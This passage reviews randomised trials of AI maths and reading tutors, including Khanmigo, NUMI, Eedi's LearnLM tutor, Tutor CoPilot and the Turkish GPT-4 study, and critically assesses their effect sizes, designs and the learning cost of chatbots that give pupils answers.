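Oreopoulos and Low had message records for 563 pupils in the second year, when practice was highest. They matched the messages to about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Pupils made a mistake in 56,362 of these sessions.

Ninety-six percent of pupils sent the tutor at least one message, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 percent of sessions that contained a mistake. The median for all sessions was 14 percent, so making a mistake made pupils only a little more likely to ask for help. When pupils did write after a mistake, they sent a median of three messages per conversation.

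| Kind of message | Share of pupils' messages |
|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4 percent |
| Click on a ready-made prompt | 24.2 percent |
| Maths question or step of reasoning | 14.5 percent |
| "idk", yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6 percent |
| Off-task | 9.3 percent |

Over the school year, pupils sent an average of about 24 messages each that contained a question or a step of reasoning. One pupil asked what "perpendicular" meant, and another explained choosing 60 degrees because the angle was smaller than a right angle and the other options were all larger. In contrast, one pupil requested an essay on the history of pizza, and another demanded the answer, saying the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in trying again.

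The large share of short answers is hard to interpret because Khanmigo is instructed to ask questions, and a number is often a good reply. A pupil who types "6 x 8" when Khanmigo asks where 48 came from may have thought carefully or very little.

Oreopoulos and Low think the tutor mostly failed to reach pupils for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Asking for help takes effort immediately, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later, and struggling pupils are the least likely to ask. Khan Academy's leaders called the tutor "a non-event" for most pupils and said many found it hard to put their questions into words.

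On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo easier to reach by having its window open shortly after each page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. After the trial, Khan Academy redesigned the software so that Khanmigo becomes active during practice without waiting for the pupil. The trial did not test that version, but NUMI's tutor already worked in a similar way.

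### A tutor that responds to every first mistake

In March 2026, teachers in 20 Hamilton County schools used one maths lesson for state test revision with NUMI. Oreopoulos and colleagues analysed 6,997 pupils in grades six to eight. When each pupil logged in, the software randomly assigned them one of two topics, with or without the AI tutor, and with or without a mastery rule of three correct answers in a row. Pupils without the tutor had the same videos, problems and worked solutions, so the comparison isolates the tutor's effect, which the Khanmigo trial could not do.

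A week later, 6,327 of the pupils took a four-question test. Two questions covered the topic they had practised and two covered the other topic, so the researchers could measure what each pupil had gained from practising.

Pupils used this tutor far more than Khanmigo. On average, those who had both the tutor and the mastery rule attempted about ten problems, pressed the help button twice and went through 2.3 walk-throughs. Of these pupils, 42 percent typed at least one substantive message about the maths.

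The clearest improvement came straight after mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils without the tutor got the next attempt right 32 percent of the time, and the tutor raised this by 8.5 percentage points. Pupils with the tutor needed 2.2 attempts on average to get back to a correct answer, compared with 3.2 without it, but they took longer, at 8.2 minutes instead of 5.3. They were no more likely to go on to three correct answers in a row after a mistake.

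Oreopoulos and colleagues warn that pupils with the tutor made fewer mistakes, so these figures compare slightly different pupils in the two groups. Hints from the help button also account for part of the improvement, including most of the tutor's small advantage on the second question after pupils got the first one wrong. On the third question, after pupils got the second one wrong, an advantage of 5.9 points remains even after a cautious allowance for the hints.

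The extra time left pupils with less of the lesson for other work. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor completed 6.9 problems in the first exercise, compared with 9.8 for those without it. Since many pupils never reached the second exercise, Oreopoulos and colleagues put most weight on the test question that matched the first. A week later, 40.2 percent of the mastery-rule pupils with the tutor got that question right, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). Both groups scored 34 percent on the corresponding question from the unpractised topic, which suggests that the difference came from the practice.

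A gain of 3.2 percentage points on a question that 37 percent of pupils get right is about 0.07 SD. That is small, but a single lesson could hardly produce more, and for pupils with neither the tutor nor the rule, practice raised the share answering the first-exercise question correctly by only about 4 points.

The results for all four groups are less encouraging. These are averages over both questions on the practised topic.

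| | Practised questions right | Lead over unpractised topic |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tutor nor mastery rule | 39.0 percent | 5.4 points |
| Mastery rule only | 37.0 percent | 4.9 points |
| Tutor only | 37.0 percent | 4.7 points |
| Tutor and mastery rule | 39.2 percent | 6.2 points |

Pupils who had both the tutor and the mastery rule did better than pupils who had only one of them, but no better than pupils who had plain practice with worked solutions. The rule led pupils to attempt more problems and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three right in a row, but it did not raise their scores a week later. The tutor may therefore have made up for a weakness in the rule rather than improved on ordinary practice. All the differences in the last column could be due to chance, since the margin of error for these comparisons is about 3 points either way.

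That column also shows the result the researchers had named as their main one. Liut, Oreopoulos and Sangu (2026) defined the primary outcome in a public trial registry entry, *NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice*, as the score on the practised topic minus the score on the unpractised one. They filed the entry on 9 April, after the test week, and the paper cites a different entry. Registering this late gives less protection against choosing the most favourable result than registering before the trial. In the entry, they also calculated that 8,000 pupils would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.09 SD between any two of the four groups, so an effect of 0.07 SD was always likely to be uncertain.

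Oreopoulos and colleagues report that the tutor produced a gain of 5.9 points on harder topics and none on easier ones. This finding is doubtful because pupils without the tutor got 44 percent of the test questions right on the supposedly harder topics and only 30 percent on the easier ones.

In FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, Oreopoulos described the result as "some hints that it has some positive value against no AI at all", which is a fair summary of the comparison under the mastery rule. It would take a longer trial to find out whether weeks of such lessons would add up to a larger gain, or whether the slower pace would leave pupils covering too little material.

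### Three trials with larger effects

Trials of three other tools found effects several times as large as Khanmigo's, on smaller samples. Henkel and colleagues tested Rori in 11 schools in Ghana run by Rising Academies, the network that created it. Pupils in five schools used Rori on a phone for two half-hour study periods a week, and pupils in the other six did not have it.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports parallel trials of Medly in biology, chemistry and physics. Medly is an English platform for GCSE revision. GCSEs are the exams pupils in England take at about 16. The platform sets exam-style questions, marks written answers against the exam boards' criteria and steers pupils towards their weak areas.

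The third tool, Google's Learn Your Way, adapts textbook chapters instead of tutoring by chat. Google's LearnLM team explains in *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model rewrites a chapter for the pupil's grade and for an interest such as basketball, then adds quizzes, slides, an audio lesson and a mind map. It is relevant here because it shows how much a language model can do for a pupil who never types a question. Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, tested it with 60 high school pupils from the Chicago area.

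| | Rori | Medly | Learn Your Way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the final test | 477 | 644 | 58 |
| Time with the tool | An hour a week, February to August 2023 | Four activities of about 30 minutes | One session of up to 40 minutes |
| Comparison | No Rori in study periods | Revision with any other materials | The same chapter as a PDF |
| Effect | 0.36 SD | 0.33 SD | About 0.5 SD |

Extra learning time could explain much of the Rori and Learn Your Way results. The Rori group got an additional hour of maths practice every week, and the trial had no group that spent the hour on ordinary exercises. Much of Rori would work without a language model, since it consists of more than 500 short lessons with explanations, practice questions and hints. The AI mainly interprets what pupils type and talks with them about their goals and study habits. In the Learn Your Way trial, pupils who used the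 tool spent 31 minutes on average, while those who read the PDF spent 22. Heldreth and colleagues found no link between time and scores within either group, but 30 pupils per group is too few to rule one out.

The Learn Your Way pupils also answered quizzes as they read, while the PDF group only read. Self-testing is a well-established way to remember a text, so the quizzes may explain the higher scores. All 30 pupils with the tool used the quizzes, and those who also tried the slides, audio or other formats did not score significantly higher. Three to seven days after the session, the Learn Your Way group averaged 4.7 out of 6 on a short test and the PDF group 4.0. Heldreth and colleagues tested only whether the tool did better, not whether it did worse, which halves the p-value. The usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for both this result and the one on the day of the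 session.

Medly's trials had a fairer comparison. Both groups were meant to revise the same topic for half an hour a week, and some pupils in the comparison group used other digital tools such as Sparx Science. After four weeks, pupils given Medly scored 14.0 marks out of 35 on average, and the others scored 11.4. Pupils given Medly did better in all three subjects, by 0.31 SD in physics, 0.32 in chemistry and 0.52 in biology, but the differences between subjects were not reliable.

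However, the test was close to what Medly teaches, with five GCSE-style questions on the topic the pupils had revised. An AI marked the answers, and the class teacher, who may well have known which pupils had used Medly, checked and approved the marks. In the older studies of human tutoring, effects on the researchers' own tests were about three times as large as on standardised tests. If the same held for Medly, the 0.33 SD effect would be about 0.1 SD on a standardised test, though a ratio from human tutoring is only a rough guide.

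Missing pupils weaken two of the three trials. In the Medly trials, 31 percent of those who took the first test did not take the second, with a larger loss in the comparison group (33 percent) than in the Medly group (28 percent). In Ghana, about 30 percent of the Rori group and 20 percent of the comparison group dropped out of the data, and those who left had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues compared each pupil's progress rather than final scores, which helps, but weaker pupils may also progress at a different rate.

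The Rori result is also less certain than its p-value of under 0.001 suggests. The trial randomised 11 schools, but Henkel and colleagues analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been randomised separately. If a tenth of the variation in progress lay between schools, the sample would give only as much information as about 90 independent pupils. The difference of 3 marks out of 35 would then be roughly twice its standard error, just short of significance with so few schools. If schools differed less, the result would be significant. Some older pupils also had full marks on the first test, which covered grades three to five, so the trial could not measure anything they learned.

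WhatWorked Education, which analysed Eedi's trials, also evaluated Medly. The original Medly evaluation reported larger effects for pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. Harrison and colleagues, several of whom work for the firm, now decline to attribute those larger effects to heavier use.

Harrison and colleagues recommend running many short trials like these because the tools change before a long trial can produce results. Repeating a trial on each new version would show whether a gain was due to chance. It would not correct for a test that matches the product too closely, because every repetition would use the same kind of test.

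## AI tutoring led or checked by a teacher or tutor

Khanmigo and NUMI sent replies to pupils without an adult reading them first. Other trials involved an adult. In British schools, tutors approved or rewrote every message an AI drafted. In an American tutoring service, an AI suggested replies to a human tutor, who chose what to send. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, teachers ran lessons in which pupils worked with a chatbot. An adult can catch errors, notice a frustrated pupil and keep a class working, but adults' time makes tutoring expensive.

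### Tutors who approve each message

In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. The schools already used Eedi's maths platform for an hour a week. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* sets out what happened when a pupil in an AI-tutored session got the first question of a unit wrong:

1. The platform worked out the likely misconception from the wrong option that the pupil had picked.
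2. It sent the question, the wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception to LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted for teaching. The instructions told LearnLM to draft a short question that would lead the pupil to the mistake without giving the answer.
3. One of 17 tutors, all of them qualified teachers, read the draft and then approved, edited or replaced it.
4. The pupil replied, and the cycle began again. When the conversation ended, the pupil tried the same question a second time.

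The platform randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints and 74 to tutoring. Each time a pupil in the tutoring group needed help, the tutor was randomly assigned either to write alone or to check LearnLM's drafts. The same pupil could therefore get both kinds of tutoring, and the chat window looked the same for both.

| Percent correct after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM checked by a tutor |
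|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| At least one later try in the unit | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

The first two rows are weak evidence of learning, because the pupil had just talked through the same problem with a tutor. The first question of the next unit is a better test, because it covered a new topic that built on the last one and the pupil answered it without help. Pupils tutored by LearnLM were 5.5 percentage points more likely to answer it correctly than pupils tutored by humans, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +12.4.

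The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that AI tutoring with a human in the loop had a real advantage over human tutors. In the usual two-sided test, that would correspond to a p-value of about 0.12, well short of statistical significance. Eedi nevertheless announced that the AI tutoring had outperformed the human tutors.

Eedi later suggested that the AI made pupils reflect, whereas the human tutors focused on fixing the error quickly. The tutors' accounts fit this. One said that she used to try to identify the misconception herself, while LearnLM asked pupils why they had chosen their answer. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. If they then used the same questions when they tutored alone, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors.

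The tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged and altered only a character or two in another 2 percent, usually to remove an emoji. They changed the pace in 44 percent of the edits, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood. One tutor said that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest. Another fifth of the edits changed the tone. LearnLM also had no record of earlier sessions, so it could not greet a pupil as someone it had already helped, even after two sessions.

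When the tutors reviewed the edits afterwards, they found nothing harmful and only five factual errors. That rate is much lower than the physics system's, which was wrong in one case in five, though LearnLM had the advantage of an expert's explanation of each misconception. The review covered only the messages that tutors had changed, so the count would not include any error that a tutor read and approved.

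The trial did not test whether AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", although FutureEd's *Research Notes* drew that conclusion from it. An adult changed a quarter of the messages, often to stop a pupil from giving up, and nobody measured what would have happened if LearnLM's original messages had been sent.

The trial did not show that checking LearnLM's drafts saves money. Tutors switched between checking drafts and tutoring alone within the same lesson, so the researchers could not measure how many pupils a tutor could handle each way. When asked to choose LearnLM's most useful feature, 82 percent of the tutors chose being able to support several pupils at once. In an informal test after the trial, tutors handled more conversations at once with LearnLM's help.

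### The 2026 trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind designed a larger trial to see whether these gains would build up over a term and appear on an independent test. They filed the plan, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), in a public registry a few days before the tutoring began in April. The only primary outcome was the score on Star Maths, a standardised test that adjusts its questions to the pupil's answers.

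The pupils were in Years 8 to 10 at ten British schools. Chance put each pupil in one of four groups for the whole trial, and the group determined what followed a wrong answer:

- static practice, meaning recorded videos and practice questions
- an AI tutor that knew the question, the wrong answer and the likely misconception
- the same AI tutor with extra information about the pupil, such as earlier misconceptions and a habit of rushing
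- a human tutor who typed without help from the AI

As in 2025, a human tutor checked every message from the AI tutors. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the company mainly wanted to know how much difference information about the individual pupil makes. Eedi's AI tutor appears only after a wrong answer, discusses only the idea behind that question, and then returns the pupil to the lesson.

Eedi has since published its full findings. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports that 1,179 pupils took part, for one lesson of 30 to 35 minutes a week over ten weeks. Tutored pupils got 56 to 58 percent of similar follow-up questions right, compared with 43 percent after static practice. The AI and human tutors did about equally well. The AI had been ahead in 2025, but on the next topic rather than on a similar question.

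The gain did not show up on the standardised test. Among the 916 pupils who sat Star Maths before and after the trial, those with an AI tutor scored about the same as those with static practice. Those with a human tutor scored slightly lower, probably because tutored pupils spent longer on each mistake and covered less material. Pupils with NUMI's tutor in Tennessee also completed fewer problems per lesson.

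A null result was likely even if the tutoring worked. Ten weekly lessons total five to six hours. At the rate measured for Khan Academy in the United States, that much practice would add less than 0.03 SD, so a tutor that doubled what pupils learned per hour would add only about another 0.03 SD. If the 916 pupils were divided among the groups as planned, the comparison of AI tutoring with static practice had a margin of error of about ±0.12 SD. The trial can rule out the large gain on Star Maths that a school might have hoped for from the follow-up questions, but it cannot distinguish a small gain from none.

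Missing scores add to the uncertainty. More than a fifth of the 1,179 pupils had no score for one of the two tests, and Eedi had announced 1,525 pupils when the trial launched. The missing data may not have biased the result, since pupils were randomised individually and the groups sat in the same classrooms, but pupils who find a maths lesson discouraging may be more likely to miss the test.

The extra information about each pupil made little difference. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, said the AI already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer, so the rest was probably unnecessary. The finding is useful to developers because records of a pupil's past work raise privacy questions and take effort to assemble. But the evidence is modest. The researchers calculated that the full sample gave them only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between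 the two AI tutors.

Girls with any kind of tutor tended to score slightly better on Star Maths than girls with static practice, while tutored boys scored worse than boys with static practice, especially if their tutor was human. The researchers suggest that some boys took a conversation after every mistake as a sign of failure, or that typed chat favours confident readers and writers. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result. The plan did not list a comparison of girls and boys among its outcomes, and the human-tutor group of about 170 pupils probably included only 80 or 90 boys. Eedi's next trials should test the difference before anyone designs a tutor around it.

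### Larger trials without the constant check

Groot told The 74 that keeping an expert tutor on every conversation is expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026, Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI writes to pupils directly and a human steps in only when a conversation goes wrong. This will be a much better test of the kind of tutoring a school could afford. It may also show whether the 2025 edits for pace and tone affected learning.

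*Bridging the Gap*, a registry entry from July 2026, describes a trial for low-income pupils in the United Kingdom. The AI opens a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a live human tutor joins when the pupil asks for help. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* lists about 236 classes and 5,900 pupils in the 2026–27 school year, with Star Math as the test.

The researchers planned the sample around an effect of 0.2 SD, which is optimistic. Pupils using Eedi's platform without an AI tutor gained between 0.10 and 0.17 SD after a year, and the tutored pupils of 2026 made no measurable gain beyond that. J-PAL describes the comparison as business as usual. If this means that the comparison classes do not use Eedi, the trial will measure the combined effect of the platform and the tutor, and a positive result would not show that conversation with the tutor helped.

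Eedi has also announced an American trial with Imagine Learning, a company that sells school software.

### AI that advises the tutor

With Tutor CoPilot, the human tutor leads the conversation and the AI gives the tutor advice that the pupil never sees, which reverses the roles in the British trials. Researchers at Stanford University built it with FEV Tutor, an American company whose tutors taught pupils by online chat. The makers told Education Week (2024) that many such tutors are novices who still have a lot to learn on the job after their training. CoPilot was meant to help them when a pupil makes a mistake.

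If a pupil types 4/10 for 3/4 + 1/6, a novice tutor might write "Good try! Remember the common denominator", which gives away the method without finding out what the pupil was thinking. A tutor with CoPilot sees three suggested replies and can send one, edit it or ask for new ones. The team had first tried general tools such as ChatGPT on FEV's data. They then drew on records of experienced educators thinking aloud to make the advice more like a good teacher's.

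J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial that ran from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils, all from schools with many poor families in one southern district. According to J-PAL, pupils qualified for tutoring if they had scored below grade level on the previous spring's state test. Whether a pupil's tutor had CoPilot was decided at random.

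FutureEd reports that pupils whose tutors had the AI tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, roughly 0.08 SD on a narrow measure. The effect is small, but it is a gain over human tutoring alone rather than over an ordinary lesson. The gain was up to 9 points for pupils of less experienced and lower-rated tutors.

In their messages, tutors with CoPilot were 10 percentage points more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement. LearnLM's supervisors also spoke of learning to ask better questions. The change in questioning is a plausible explanation for the gain, but it is unproven because nobody randomised the kind of question tutors asked.

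CoPilot may be most useful in programmes that rely on beginner tutors. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, cite an average effect of 0.59 SD for tutoring by certified teachers and 0.21 SD for tutoring by non-professionals. A tool that narrows this gap would be valuable, but it would not help with the shortage of sessions in large programmes.

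The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* advises schools to prioritise AI that supports tutors over AI that replaces them, and says that tools for tutors have the strongest results so far. Fesler and colleagues also highlight the benefit to less experienced tutors. These judgements are not fully independent, because the Accelerator is a Stanford centre and Susanna Loeb co-wrote both the CoPilot trial and Fesler and colleagues' review. The CoPilot result comes from one trial of about two months, which measured mastery of the lesson's topic.

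### Human tutors added to practice software

A group at Carnegie Mellon University adds human tutors to adaptive practice software. Its papers call the software an "AI tutor", but it has no conversational tutor. Pupils work through problems on their own screens while a person watches the class and steps in where needed.

Gurung and colleagues studied 635 pupils in grades five to eight at one American middle school in 2024–25. In the autumn the pupils practised on the maths platform IXL with no tutor. In the spring, university students joined as tutors by video call twice a week, for sessions with about 30 minutes of practice. Pupils who had scored below their grade's median on the state test were about four to a tutor, who checked in without being asked and had roughly seven and a half minutes for each pupil. Pupils above the median were about ten to a tutor and had to ask for help.

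Compared with the autumn, pupils near the median spent 25 percent more time on task, became proficient in 36 percent more skills and grew 61 percent more on MAP, the standardised test used in Tennessee. These are large changes for a few minutes of a student's attention. But no group stayed on IXL alone in the spring, so the study cannot separate the tutors' effect from that of anything else that changed at the school between the two terms. The researchers used national norms to allow for the growth usual in each term, but these do not account for a new teacher or extra revision before the state test.

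The comparison between the two kinds of help has a stronger design, because pupils just below and just above the median are nearly alike. At the median, there was no significant difference in growth, time or skills. Pupils with an active tutor grew more on average (p = 0.065), and the advantage seemed larger for those further below the median. If that holds up, a school with few tutors should assign them to the weakest pupils and let the rest ask for help when they need it.

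Earlier trials in the same paper show how much the results depend on pupils attending and doing the work. In one year-long randomised trial, four pupils shared an in-person tutor, who taught two of them each day while the other two used software, and the pairs swapped daily. Pupils gained 0.23 SD on the state test, close to the 0.26 SD from a similar programme with a tutor every day, at 30 percent lower cost. Pupils in a programme with remote tutors gained only 0.05 SD, and their use of the software varied widely.

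Gurung and colleagues report that remote pupils who met the recommended amount gained 0.26 SD, and they conclude that remote tutoring can match in-person tutoring if a school runs it well. The 0.26 SD figure has the same weakness as other results for heavy users, so schools should plan around the 0.05 SD figure.

Across this work, weaker pupils benefited more from the human than from the software. In an earlier Carnegie Mellon study, without random assignment, remote tutors had no significant effect on pupils' state test scores overall, but pupils one SD below the average gained 0.15 SD. Weaker pupils had also used the software less. In an older classroom study, the software showed teachers which pupils were struggling, the teachers went to those pupils, and the class as a whole learned more than a class taught as usual.

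### Lessons that a teacher runs around a chatbot

The largest gains in a short time come from countries where classes are big and most pupils are behind. In Sierra Leone, teachers led maths lessons in which pupils used a tutor built on Google's Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the Impact of Learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that those pupils were 0.258 SD ahead of the comparison group after eight weeks, and equates this gain with more than a year of typical progress there.

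At the rate pupils learned with Khan Academy in the United States, a gain of 0.258 SD would take about 55 hours of practice, or nearly seven hours a week for eight weeks. Pupils in Sierra Leone must therefore have learned far more per hour, as pupils did in the supervised Khan Academy trial in Uttar Pradesh. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) predicts a smaller effect in schools where pupils start at a higher level, which fits the trials of practice platforms in India.

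DeepMind ran this trial of its own company's product, Gemini, with Fab AI, a group that works on AI in education. The country's education ministry, the Gates Foundation and Google's charitable arm supported the trial. The result may still be right, but a repeat by researchers with no stake in Gemini would be useful.

Accounts of the trial also differ on its size. Most report 1,763 pupils, but the Stanford review of November 2026 reports 1,423. The lower figure may leave out pupils without a final score. If so, about a fifth of the sample is missing, which could bias the result unless the two groups lost similar pupils.

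*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank test of an after-school English programme in Nigeria for pupils in their first year of senior secondary school. For six weeks, pupils came to a computer room for sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The teacher introduced a topic from the curriculum, gave pupils a prompt to start the conversation, and went round the room while they worked. Copilot had no teaching instructions, so the teacher and the prompt provided the guidance that an AI tutor's developers usually build in.

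Pupils randomly selected for the programme scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test than the comparison group. Part of the test covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the programme taught and the comparison group had little chance to learn. The effect on English alone was 0.23 SD. The comparison pupils had no after-school lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of extra hours with a teacher. Another group that spent the same afternoons studying English with a teacher and a textbook would have made this possible.

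Brookings, an American research institute, argues that tutoring programmes with generative AI could help most in schools with large classes and little teaching time. The average results in Sierra Leone and Nigeria support that. Within classes in both countries, however, the pupils who started with the highest scores gained most, and DeepMind describes the widening gap as a problem to solve. Pupils who read well and know what they don't understand can get useful answers from a chatbot more easily. The teachers in these lessons did not offset that advantage, but the Carnegie Mellon tutors, who helped weaker pupils first, may have done.

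Girls gained more than boys in the Nigerian trial, and seem to have done so in Eedi's 2026 trial too. Typed conversation may suit girls better on average, because they tend to be stronger readers at that age, but neither trial tested this explanation.

### Whether an AI tutor is as good as a human one

On 1 December 2026, Tes, a British magazine for teachers, reported the opposite of Eedi's finding. Its article *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* describes a study from the exam board and publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment, in which one AI tool struggled to give students good feedback. The publisher's own summary, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, reports that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one teaching by a person. The students were aged 16 and over, at a single college in England.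 According to China Science Daily (2026), the AI may have helped them persist with hard problems, but human teachers were better at helping them master those problems and at easing stress.

The study covered one college and one tool, so it cannot show how AI tutors compare with people in general. It is still useful to set against Eedi's trials, where the conditions favoured the AI. Eedi's software identified the misconception for the model to address, a qualified teacher corrected the model's drafts, and the maths questions were multiple-choice with one right answer. A 16-year-old stuck halfway through a long problem needs someone to read the working and find the mistake, which is harder than responding to a known error. Models also improve quickly, so a result for one tool may not hold for the next.

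The human tutors in Eedi's trials were also at a disadvantage, because they typed to whichever pupil had just made a mistake and the conversation ended when the mistake was fixed. In the tutoring behind the usual benchmark of 0.3 SD, the same person meets the same pupils several times a week for months. Such programmes work because they depend on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged", according to the National Student Support Accelerator, quoted in LA School Report. Eedi's result therefore suggests that an AI with a human check can explain a mistake in a chat about as well as a teacher can. It does not show whether an AI can get a reluctant pupil to keep coming back. Robinson and colleagues' reading trials showed that having a person there is not always enough to do that either.

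### England's plan for disadvantaged pupils

The British government plans to offer AI tutoring to disadvantaged pupils in England. When it announced the scheme, the Department for Education cited research by the Education Endowment Foundation showing that one-to-one tuition speeds up learning by about five months on average. According to Schools Week, the tutors in that research were teachers, teaching assistants or other adults. Becky Francis, who heads the foundation, called tutoring one of the best-evidenced approaches for pupils who need extra help, but said that the evidence on AI provision "is in its infancy". The researchers in the Tes report also called the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking".

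The five-month figure is not a sound basis for predicting what the scheme will achieve. The nearest British evidence is Eedi's 2026 trial, in which AI tutors with a human check did not measurably raise scores on a standardised test. Disadvantaged pupils are also more likely to be behind, and stronger pupils gained most from software in Sierra Leone, Nigeria and the American Khan Academy data.

The amount of tutoring will also matter. The foundation found that tuition works best in sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. Over ten weeks, that is 15 to 25 hours, about three to four times as much as the pupils in Eedi's trial received.

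## What happens to learning when the AI gives the answer

In most of the trials above, developers had set the AI to withhold the final answer, or an adult was in the room. Pupils doing homework alone usually have a general chatbot, which gives them the answer if they ask. The Education Endowment Foundation cites a National Literacy Trust report in which two thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds were using AI to support their literacy and learning.

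Offloading does not always harm learning. A pupil who has a chatbot work out 17 × 23 in the middle of a physics problem misses a little arithmetic practice and may think harder about the physics. But if the chatbot solves the whole problem, the pupil misses the practice the homework was meant to provide.

### Why practice needs effort

To answer a question unaided, a pupil has to remember a method, choose it over others and notice when it fails. Much of the benefit of practice comes from that work. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a review that ranks practice tests, including exercises like homework, among the most effective ways to study, well ahead of rereading for the same amount of time. It also cites experiments in which practice tests helped people understand new material taught afterwards. A pupil who skips the exercises may therefore learn less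 from the next lesson too.

Suppose the pupil who added 3/4 and 1/6 has ten such sums for homework. Working alone, the pupil might get four right, but would have to think about common denominators each time. With a chatbot, the pupil can hand in ten right answers without thinking about denominators. The teacher sees full marks, and the gap in the pupil's understanding shows up only on a test without the chatbot.

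Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, describe the trade-off with a simple economic model of a student writing an essay. The student divides effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. Both build knowledge, and the quality of the essay depends on the writing and on what the student knows. In the model, when AI acts as a tutor, the student learns more from the same amount of research and so has a reason to read more. When it acts as a ghostwriter, the essay's quality no longer depends on the student's own work, so a student who mainly wants a good mark puts less effort into both research and writing. The submitted essay can improve in either case, so only an unaided test can distinguish them.

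### The Turkish trial

The best-known trial with school pupils is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. It took place in autumn 2023 at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's curriculum. Each session had three parts:

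1. The teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board.
2. Pupils worked through practice problems, with or without AI.
3. Pupils sat an exam with no books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one of the practice problems.

The researchers assigned each class to one kind of practice for all four sessions. One group had only its textbooks and notes. A second had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, with a short instruction to tutor the pupil through the problem and do what the pupil asked. The rest had a guarded tutor built on the same model, with much longer instructions that included the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected and advice on responding to each. The guarded tutor was also instructed to ask for the pupil's working, offer hints in small steps and never give the full solution.

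Graders hired from outside the school marked the work. The table gives average marks out of 100, adjusted for pupils' earlier grades.

| | Practice, with any help allowed | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group during practice and 17 percent lower in the exam. Because exam marks were low, the 17 percent loss was only 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.2 SD, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.35 SD. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice marks but left exam marks about the same as without it, give or take 0.09 SD. Practice marks therefore showed almost nothing about what pupils had learned.

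The plain chatbot could have harmed learning by teaching wrong methods or by letting pupils skip the work. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right 51 percent of the time. If pupils had absorbed its bad reasoning, their exam losses would have been larger on problems matching those where its reasoning tended to go wrong, but they were not. Pupils also lost about as many practice marks to the chatbot's arithmetic errors as to its faulty methods. Pupils who read the working should have caught arithmetic errors more often than faulty methods, so many were probably just copying.

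The chat records fit this. Pupils with the plain chatbot most often simply asked for the answer. Pupils with the guarded tutor sent more messages per problem, and over the four sessions they increasingly attempted answers or asked for help with a step.

Current models make far fewer mistakes on school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023. If copying caused the drop in exam marks, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice marks further without reversing that drop. It would also give pupils less reason to check its answers.

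Pupils who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The plain chatbot narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

The pupils took the exam minutes after practising, so the trial does not show how long the loss lasted. Unlike the other AI tool, the guarded tutor had both the teachers' solutions and instructions to withhold them, so the trial cannot show which of these protected the pupils.

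### Chatbots against note-taking

Pia Kreijkes and colleagues tested reading instead of maths. In their experiment, 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied passages and took comprehension and memory tests three days later. Pupils remembered and understood more after taking notes than after using a chatbot, although most of them preferred the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes calculate that requiring pupils to take notes as well as use the chatbot raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations over the chatbot alone.

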